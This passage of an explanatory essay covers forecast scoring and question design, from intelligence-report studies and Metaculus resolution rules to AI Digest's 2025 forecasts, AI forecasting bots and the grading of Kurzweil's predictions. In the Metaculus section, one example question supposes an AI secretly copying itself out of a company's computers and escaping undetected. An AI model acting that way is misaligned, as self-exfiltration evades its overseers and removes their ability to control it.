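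One estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so by mid-2009 at 70%, 50% and 30%. Two judges then disagreed about whether it had happened, so the claim went unscored.

The judges settled 187 of the 237 events. When two judges ruled on the same event, they agreed 79% of the time. The documents were well calibrated, with the share of events that happened falling, on average, within about 11 percentage points of the probability readers had inferred. The average gap between probability and outcome was still 0.356, which looks poor given that saying 50% every time would give 0.5.

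Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference to what analysts choose to write about. Analysts concentrate on hard questions and mostly mention things they think will probably happen. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster published only their 75% forecasts, the average gap between forecast and outcome would be $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. AI scenarios are selective in the same way, so a poor error score may reflect the author's choice of subject as much as their judgement.

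Readers interpreted 11 of the documents years later, when they could have known what had happened. Hindsight doesn't seem to have raised those documents' scores. The judgements in the three documents that readers interpreted in advance were about equally well calibrated, and better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

A later study, Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), was less encouraging. It took 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them on the agencies' internal prediction market. The market's average gap was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416. But many reports were too vague for a fair comparison. Readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader interpreted.

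The reports also overpredicted. Only a third of the events that they seemed to give about a 70% chance happened. This might be partly because of how the researchers rewrote vague passages. In their fictional example, "widespread internal violence" becomes a confrontation with at least 100 deaths in a week, which is presumably less likely. But the 28 questions that kept the vague wording did no better, so this can't be the main explanation.

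Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objects that the readers' interpretations of the reports had a correlation of 0.52 with their own beliefs, which they had recorded just beforehand. Some correlation is expected, since a sensible reader and a sensible report will often agree. A more serious problem is that the readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, while their interpretations of the reports scored worse, at 0.252. So the study can't show whether the market beat the analysts who wrote the reports or only the readers' interpretations of them.

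The reports may still have been useful. When readers revised their own forecasts after reading them, their average score improved to 0.150, though they had also just been asked to think about recent news, which may explain some of the improvement. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's apparent forecast, and 32 of those moves were towards the truth. Readers can apparently learn something from a report, or a scenario, even when they reject its predictions.

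### The Canadian forecasts

The best evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts themselves gave each forecast a probability out of ten in internal drafts, but the finished reports did not include these numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes.

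Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew how often the events happened overall and forecast that rate every time would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients.

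It was also easy to correct. Replacing each 75% with 90%, each 25% with 10%, and so on, cut the average miscalibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the correction also turned 90% into 100%, and the log score gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 100% doesn't happen. Since Mandel and Barnes chose the correction to fit these forecasts, it might work less well on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

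*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that intelligence agencies have been trying to correct the wrong bias by training analysts to avoid overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. It warns that this will make forecasts less informative.

The forecasts may have been accurate because they were easy. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries don't start a war in any given half-year. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for this explanation, partly because the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest. But key judgements can be easy too, so a stronger test would compare the forecasts with those of someone who always predicts that nothing will change.

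Many of the unit's statements never received a score:

- The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 25% explained past or current events and 15% were conditional forecasts. That left 2,315 unconditional forecasts.
- About 16% of these had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate.
- About 20% of the remaining 1,943 had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast wasn't precise enough.

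After a few other exclusions, the 1,514 scored forecasts made up 39% of all the judgements. Leaving out the other judgements probably doesn't explain the good results. When Mandel and Barnes treated the forecasts without numbers as 50% forecasts, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies have also tried to improve the reasoning that comes before a forecast. The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described in the 1999 book from the Center for the Study of Intelligence. Suppose an AI company suddenly stops publishing its models' test results. An analyst who wanted to know why would take these steps:

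1. List the possible explanations. Perhaps the company's AI has leapt ahead and it is hiding this, perhaps progress has stalled and it is hiding that, or perhaps progress is normal and its lawyers have advised silence.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to have appeared and hasn't.
3. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate it against every explanation. This makes it harder to collect support for a favourite.
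4. Discard any item that fits all the explanations.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence counts against them, not by how much fits.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items, and write down what future events would change it.

The percentages in the matrix below are invented probabilities of seeing each item if the explanation is true. The standard method uses only the words.

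| Evidence | Hidden leap | Hidden stall | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive praises the next model | Fits (95%) | Fits (95%) | Fits (95%) |
| Several senior researchers leave | Against (20%) | Fits (40%) | Fits (30%) |
| The company moves researchers into sales | Against (10%) | Fits (20%) | Fits (15%) |
| A leak shows an unreleased model finishing a month-long project | Fits (60%) | Against (1%) | Fits (20%) |

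The analyst discards the chief executive's praise because chief executives praise their next model whatever is happening. That leaves two pieces of evidence against the leap, one against the stall and none against the lawyers' explanation, so the analyst prefers that explanation.

Using the percentages instead puts the leap first. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand and the items are independent under each one, the leap now has a 55% chance, the lawyers' advice 41% and the stall 4%. Counting put the leap last because two mild surprises counted for more than one enormous one. It also favoured the lawyers' explanation because that explanation ruled nothing out, and a vague scenario has the same advantage over a precise one.

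Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. *Confirmation bias in complex analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour the hypothesis they already held, but only among those with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts who hadn't. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

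For someone grading AI scenarios, the matrix therefore seems most useful for discarding evidence that can't distinguish between the scenarios. Likelihood ratios are a better way to weigh the remaining evidence.

### Warning lists

The last step of the matrix produces indicators, which are events that would show one explanation or future was becoming more likely. Agencies that watch for surprise attacks keep long lists of them, such as troops moving to a border or hospitals clearing beds. These lists cause problems when every item comes from the same expected scenario.

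In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack by the West, and the KGB told its officers abroad to look for preparations. In London, the signs included lights burning late in government buildings and campaigns for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them. Government lights burn late about as often in peacetime as before an attack, and the list included no signs that peace was continuing.

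Israeli military intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1973. Its analysts were so convinced that Egypt wouldn't start a war until it had more long-range aircraft and missiles that they discounted a strong warning sign, taking a huge build-up of Egyptian troops for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked that October.

A watch list for an AI takeoff could fail in both ways. Rising investment, secretive companies and departing safety researchers would appear in a takeoff but could also appear in an investment bubble. And someone who expects a takeoff to begin with dramatic layoffs at AI companies might dismiss one that begins while the companies are still hiring.

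Directive 203 is a partial remedy. In it, ODNI asks analysts to consider plausible alternatives and identify indicators that would change the likelihood of each. A list of indicators for an AI takeoff should therefore include signs of a plateau, and whoever writes it should say which signs would count against a takeoff if they had not appeared by a given date.

### Replacing prose with numbers

The forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won was the largest test of numerical forecasting in intelligence analysis. IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence agencies, ran it from 2011 to 2015. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds* reports that the team, based at the University of Pennsylvania, made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. People working in groups did about 10% better than those working alone, and training in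 probabilistic reasoning also helped.

Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so it didn't directly compare numbers with prose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, made the comparison indirectly by rounding 888,328 forecasts to categories like those that analysts use when they write "likely" or "unlikely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision was meaningful.

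The loss from rounding a single forecast is usually small. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 78% chance, rounding that to 67.5%, the middle of the Directive's range for "likely", adds $(0.78 - 0.675)^2 \approx 0.011$ to the expected Brier score. The loss could be much larger if readers choose their own number for "likely", as readers of the US reports had to.

According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing probabilities as percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. But in 2014, Mandel and Barnes wrote that intelligence organisations still seldom kept an objective record of their accuracy. Their reasons were that analysts rarely use numbers, agencies don't routinely track what happened, and some people may worry about what a scorecard would reveal.

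Other arguments for prose are better. Some authors told Lehner and colleagues that precise wording would stop them from saying what they meant. "Backing down", for example, covers many ways a government could accept less than it wanted, and a precise question would have to pick one. An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the Directive's scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks the best work is often a quick email or phone call. A customer who only needs to know whether something is likely gains nothing from a debate over whether to call it "likely" or "very likely".

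This is reasonable for a phone call but less convincing for a written estimate, because an analyst can write "backing down" and then assign a 70% probability to a precise example in the next sentence. The same article also defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30%, which doesn't match any of the Directive's ranges.

### What carries over to AI scenarios

Much of this applies to AI scenarios. Authors can print a probability next to each important claim, where readers are most likely to use it. Graders can have one group interpret a scenario and a separate group judge what happened, as Lehner and colleagues did.

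Inferring probabilities from a scenario is harder than inferring them from an intelligence report, because a scenario narrates events without the hedges that a report contains. A reader who takes *AI 2027* literally would infer a probability close to 100% even for details that its authors thought improbable. Readers would need the authors' footnotes and interviews as well as the story, and should be able to answer that the text implies no probability.

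The finding of underconfidence shouldn't be applied to AI risk forecasts at all. The Canadian analysts were forecasting events up to about a year ahead, in regions they knew well, and their managers reviewed their work. We can't use their results to judge whether someone who gives an AI takeover a 20% chance by 2040 should have said 10% or 40%.

AI forecasters also can't easily measure their own bias. To tell whether events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time, a grader needs about 64 independent forecasts. With that many, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 64}$, or 5 percentage points, which is half the 10-point gap. The Canadian unit produced more than 200 scorable forecasts of all kinds in a typical year. If a long AI scenario provides only about three independent tests, its author would need to write about 21 such scenarios.

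Scenario authors could build a track record faster by publishing dozens of forecasts for the coming year alongside each story, on subjects that don't all depend on the speed of AI progress. A good record would show that their one-year forecasts deserve some trust, but it would be much weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2040 do.

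## What have forecasting platforms learned about writing and resolving questions?

On Metaculus, any registered user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them freely until forecasting opens. After that, only administrators can edit a question, and they try not to change its resolution terms, because a new definition can turn a good forecast into a bad one. Administrators also decide how a question resolves, and they follow the resolution criteria wherever these conflict with the background text.

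Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes instead of stating probabilities, vary more. On Manifold, which uses play money, anyone can create a market, and the creator usually decides how it resolves. Some creators borrow criteria instead of writing their own. For instance, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* resolves the same way as the Metaculus question of the same name.

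### Questions that nobody can score

Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. In 2022 it asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Some did, probably more than 100, but there was no clear evidence of the number. If the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them, Metaculus annuls the question. Forecasters get no score in either case.

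Some questions have no workable way to resolve no. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023, through hacking or fraud for example. A large loss might make the news, but nobody could show that there hadn't been one. Suppose there was a 20% chance that such a loss would come to light, and administrators would annul the question if it didn't. Forecasts would then be scored only if the question resolved yes, so someone who believed the chance was 20% would get the best score by forecasting nearly 100%. To avoid rewarding this, Metaculus annuls such questions even when the event happens.

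Many claims about AI risk could be confirmed but never ruled out. For example, "Before 2028, an AI will secretly copy itself out of a company's computers" could resolve yes if somebody found the copy, but no search could show that none exists. It would be better to ask whether an AI company or a government agency will publicly report such a copy before 2028, because the question then resolves no if neither has reported one by the deadline. However, it would also resolve no if an AI escaped and nobody found out.

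A source may also omit the figure needed to resolve a question. A question about the price of ransomware kits in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but that year's edition left the price out. Metaculus looks for an equivalent source in such cases, and it found none for this question. For questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus names a person or group in advance to decide the outcome.

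There are few figures on how often questions fail, and the rate depends heavily on who wrote the question. The share of questions that failed was about 4% for FutureSearch's automatically generated questions and about 20% for the numerical Canadian intelligence forecasts, whose authors weren't trying to write forecasting questions.

### A mobilisation that was only partial

Metaculus also asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by January 1, 2023. In September 2022 President Putin ordered a partial one. Anyone who had read only the question's headline would probably have answered no. But the fine print defined "general mobilization" differently from its usual meaning and didn't deal properly with a partial one, so the administrators decided they couldn't score anybody fairly.

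The question's writers had prepared for a clear yes or a clear no, but the Russian government did something in between. Many events in AI scenarios could also happen only partway. For example, a scenario might describe the US government nationalising an AI company, while the real government might buy a 10% stake or take over one data centre for six months. Question writers should decide how such cases would resolve, and then check that the headline still matches the criteria, because some forecasters will read only the headline.

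Forecasters can help by pointing out unclear criteria before a question closes. Metaculus demands stronger evidence from people who object only afterward, presumably because by then they may know which reading would improve their score.

### Bundles of tests for AGI

Two of Metaculus' questions try to pin down artificial general intelligence with a bundle of tests. The easier question requires a single AI system that can:

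- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

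The harder question includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with the AI and try to identify it as an AI.

One system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the last test it passes, and that test may have little to do with intelligence. AI companies rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders would struggle to confirm that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies also train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify a chatbot by asking for something that breaks the company's terms of service. An AI could therefore solve famous open problems in mathematics and still not meet the question's criteria.

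The bundle can also be too easy. A company could train one model specifically on these tasks, and it might pass them all without being good at much else. Metaculus requires the system to be "unified", which rules out joining several separate programs together but doesn't rule out narrow training. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry about the harder question, that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities might count. A very small number of traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the AI in question AGI, which brings back the vagueness that the tests were supposed to remove.

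None of the four tests requires an AI to improve other AI systems, which is the most important omission for people worried about a takeoff. Separate questions about each test, and another about AI research, would be more informative. Readers could then see which ability was late, not just that "AGI" hadn't arrived.

### The worries of 2025 as dated questions

In late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast 11 results for the end of 2025. Half of the survey was about AI's ability to do AI research, and the rest was about its effects on the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that is better and cheaper than human workers at every task.

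| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
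| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Its level for biological, chemical and nuclear risks rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% | Not scored |
| Its model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
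| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and much too low on Cybench. Some forecasters were partly predicting what companies would report on Cybench, rather than what their models could do. They expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

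Epoch AI counts the forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels for cybersecurity and autonomy as correct because they were above 50%. But the three forecasts that could be scored have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but these scores don't show much skill. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

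These questions were proxies for serious worries, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and people losing control of AI. The cyberattack questions were about a score in hacking contests and OpenAI's rating of its own models. Either could resolve yes without an attack on anyone, and criminals could have caused enormous damage with another company's AI without changing OpenAI's rating. The questions were easy to resolve, but a yes on the rating question showed only that OpenAI thought its models had become more dangerous.

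Even the benchmark results were less tidy than they look:

- The Cybench score came from Anthropic, which had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks.
- The RE-Bench score was for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better.
- The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written its analysis.

A question writer can prevent some of these arguments by specifying the version of the test, who may run it, and the deadline for publishing a result.

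AI Digest's revenue question gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting point. Applying the same growth to the correct total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure can explain roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from forecasters underestimating growth, as revenue actually rose to about 4.8 times the correct total.

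Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also forecast about $17 billion. In a review of these answers for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025 instead of December's revenue multiplied by 12. The mistake probably made no difference, because she just multiplied AI Digest's starting figure by a plausible growth rate.

The question about public concern was also awkward because someone can be worried about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem. In a single poll of 1,000 people, the rise from 0.45% to 0.625% would be about two people. Cotra would prefer to track where the typical person ranks AI among the issues, but doesn't know of a regular poll that measures this.

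### Most groups expected slower progress

AI Digest's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities, and most other groups underestimated progress by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

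Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take people three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the top score was 94% by September.

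The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, supports the same conclusion. Its superforecasters and experts both expected AI to take years longer to win Olympiad gold than it did.

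Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much this second mistake can matter. If $s$ is the score, the odds of solving a problem are $s/(1-s)$. Going from 2% to 40.7% multiplies those odds by about 34, and multiplying them by 34 again gives a score of 96%. Someone who extended the trend this way at the end of 2025 would have expected 96% by the end of 2026, close to the 94% in September. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024. Starting from there, the same method gives only 60%, so the forecast still depends heavily on the starting point, even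 though using the right scale helps.

Nearly all of Todd's examples depend on how fast AI improves, so they amount to only a few independent tests. People also didn't underestimate everything, since AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

There is only weak evidence on whether people who forecast the next year well tend to hold a particular view about long-term risk. Epoch AI split the AI Digest respondents by whether they expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 or only after that. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The split was also by expected timing rather than by worry about risk, and there were few unworried respondents to compare with the rest.

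Compared as whole groups, however, superforecasters were less worried about AI than experts in the Institute's studies, and they also underestimated AI's abilities by more. That should count against anyone who is unworried mainly because they expect slow progress. It should count much less against someone who expects rapid progress but thinks people will keep AI under control, because FrontierMath scores don't measure whether people can control AI.

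Even timelines don't follow directly from benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that people can expect high scores soon and still think AI will take decades to match human workers, because they consider the benchmarks a poor measure of what workers do. Near-term results can show that these people are wrong only if the survey includes something closer to real work. One candidate is revenue, which grew faster than nearly everyone expected.

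### Questions that no one will live to resolve

Most of today's forecasters won't live to see their forecasts of human extinction by 2100 scored, and if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to score them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a way around this. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. They learn their scores within days.

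Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three give it, because nobody gains by being the only one to change.

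If Bob and Charlie believe that Anna will do the modelling whatever happens, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can win only by doing it too. This is why Karger and colleagues want to use superforecasters, who have a reputation for accuracy to protect. They would also keep team members anonymous, so that friends on different teams can't coordinate their answers.

Their model gives the forecast that somebody should submit. If $t$ is the forecaster's own best estimate, $m$ is what they expect the other forecasters to say on average, $\alpha$ is how much they care about the truth, and $\pi$ is the size of the prize, they should report

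$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,t + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,m.$$

In the model, forecasters have no reason to expect others to disagree with them, so $t$ and $m$ are equal and everyone reports their honest estimate. But people who disagree about AI risk know that they disagree. Suppose a worried forecaster gives extinction a 20% chance, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. That forecaster should report $0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 1\%$, or about 6%. The method would make the teams look closer to agreement than they are, and the dissenter's reasons might never come up.

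Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They want researchers to treat reciprocal scores as an imperfect substitute and trust them only if they help predict outcomes that can be checked. An earlier experiment by Karger and others found that predicting other forecasters' answers was often as accurate as predicting events directly, but its questions weren't about the end of the century. Superforecasters shared a bias about AI. In 2022, a superforecaster who correctly guessed that the others expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 would have received a good reciprocal score for a date ten years too late.

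Private information is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important but obscure article may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. That calculation holds only if they search independently. If they all read the same newsletters, they could easily all miss it.

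The method seems most useful for testing whether people understand their opponents. If sceptics expect the worried group to say 90% and it says 20%, both sides learn something. But a good score shouldn't make anyone more confident that the 20% is right.

### Forecasts from machines

For questions that resolve within months, AI now forecasts about as well as professionals. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI forecasting bots, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. The lead was 0.26 points the next season, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant.

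These points come from the log score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 66% instead of 54%. A lead of 0.26 points means a probability only about 0.3% higher. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasting benchmark, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, but it relied on statistical extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, objects to this comparison. It reports that AI hasn't equalled those superforecasters in work for the company's clients, though the sample is small. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026),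 who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, thinks they are now close to human performance. The Metaculus results seem the best guide, because both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

Human forecasts of a long scenario take a lot of time. If a scenario yields 300 claims and ten professionals each spend 20 minutes on every claim, the work takes 1,000 hours. In Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), three AI forecasting companies supplied probabilities and written reasons for its questions about American democracy, while the expert forecasts covered only six events.

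Forecasting bots would let a grader attach a probability to every claim on the day a scenario comes out. The sum of these probabilities is the number of claims an informed outsider would expect to come true, so the grader would not need a sceptic's rival scenario for comparison. Bots could also supply the conditional probabilities that authors rarely have time for, such as the chance that a second company halves its research staff if the first one does. A grader could also have a bot forecast the original sentence and the finished resolution criteria separately. If the bot gives the original a 60% chance and the criteria 5%, the criteria have probably changed the claim.

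Forecasts have to be made at the time, because a current AI model asked what it would have predicted in April 2025 may give an answer influenced by later information. Adding more bots doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The bots' instructions also affect their forecasts. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most questions about elections or car sales, but for a scenario about an AI takeoff, following it means assuming part of what the sceptics are trying to prove. It also pushes forecasts toward less change, which is the direction in which most people were wrong about AI in 2025 and 2026. A grader could run the bots with and without that instruction and publish both sets of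 probabilities before any of the claims resolve.

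## How much does the verdict depend on who does the grading?

A forecast's score also depends on who judges what happened. Ray Kurzweil's predictions are a good example because several people have graded them. Kurzweil is an inventor who expects technology to improve exponentially, and his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail.

### Five grades for one futurist

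Kurzweil graded his own predictions first. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 of them "entirely correct". He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the 2009 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online. Of the eighteen people who volunteered, nine sent back marks. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group on a volunteering site called Youtopia marked nearly all the same statements.

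Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several well-known futurists, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 82%, or 94% with the "essentially correct" ones |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
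| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 statements for 2019 | 12% true, or 24% with weakly true |
| Luu | 59 for dates between 1985 and 2019 | 7% |

Only the first three rows cover roughly the same predictions. The 2019 statements looked twice as far ahead, and the assessors marked 52% of them flatly false. Luu's list draws on several books and often keeps a long sentence whole where Armstrong would have split it. Because of these differences, the 13-fold gap between Kurzweil's and Luu's results doesn't measure how much stricter Luu was.

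Armstrong's first panel must have disagreed with Kurzweil about many individual claims, though, because splitting can't explain the gap between their results. If both lists cover the same passages, Kurzweil's 102 correct predictions must contain at least 102 true statements, which is 59% of 172. The panel rated 42% true, and the figure would have been only 54% if every "cannot decide" had counted as true.

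The two groups of volunteers marked the same statements, but their results were 12 points apart. Armstrong told his panel to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, but the Youtopia instructions left this out. Some Youtopia volunteers may therefore have marked a true statement down because the one before it was false. With so few graders, one or two strict people could also have accounted for much of the gap.

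### Where the graders parted

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use displays built into their glasses. He counts this as correct because some existed, and he says he never claimed they would be common. Luu marks it wrong because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few users are enough, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it.

A good test of any charitable reading is whether it makes the prediction already true when it was made. IEEE Spectrum applies this test to Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If smartphones and tablets count as disappearance, many people in his audience probably already had a computer in their pocket that met the description. Luu doesn't apply the test consistently. He credits Kurzweil with predicting that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands by 2009, although they could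 already do that in 1999.

The graders also differed over dates. Kurzweil predicted that software for translating phone calls would be "commonly used" by 2009. He defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that came out at the end of that year, though he allowed that people could quibble about "common". Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because phone translation was still hopeless in 2010. Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions two extra years to come true because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format.

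He gave the 2019 predictions no grace period and told assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both were arguably true a year later, but because of the pandemic rather than better technology. A one-year grace period would have given Kurzweil two more correct predictions without showing that he understood anything about remote work.

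The verdict also depends on how graders treat trivial claims. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two separate predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks even though the only interesting part of his prediction was wrong. Armstrong had told graders not to penalise triviality, because claims that seem obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time.

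Luu grades compound sentences much more harshly than Armstrong does. Kurzweil predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the books, and gave the prediction no credit because the sentence said "and". Authors can raise their scores under Armstrong's method by padding a bold claim with safe ones, while adding detail lowers their scores under Luu's. Either rule would be easy to game, but a grader can avoid both problems by separating the claims and marking how difficult each one is.

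### How closely the assessors agreed

For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong measured how much assessors' marks for each statement varied. On the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly across the scale, and 2 if half the assessors said true and half said false.

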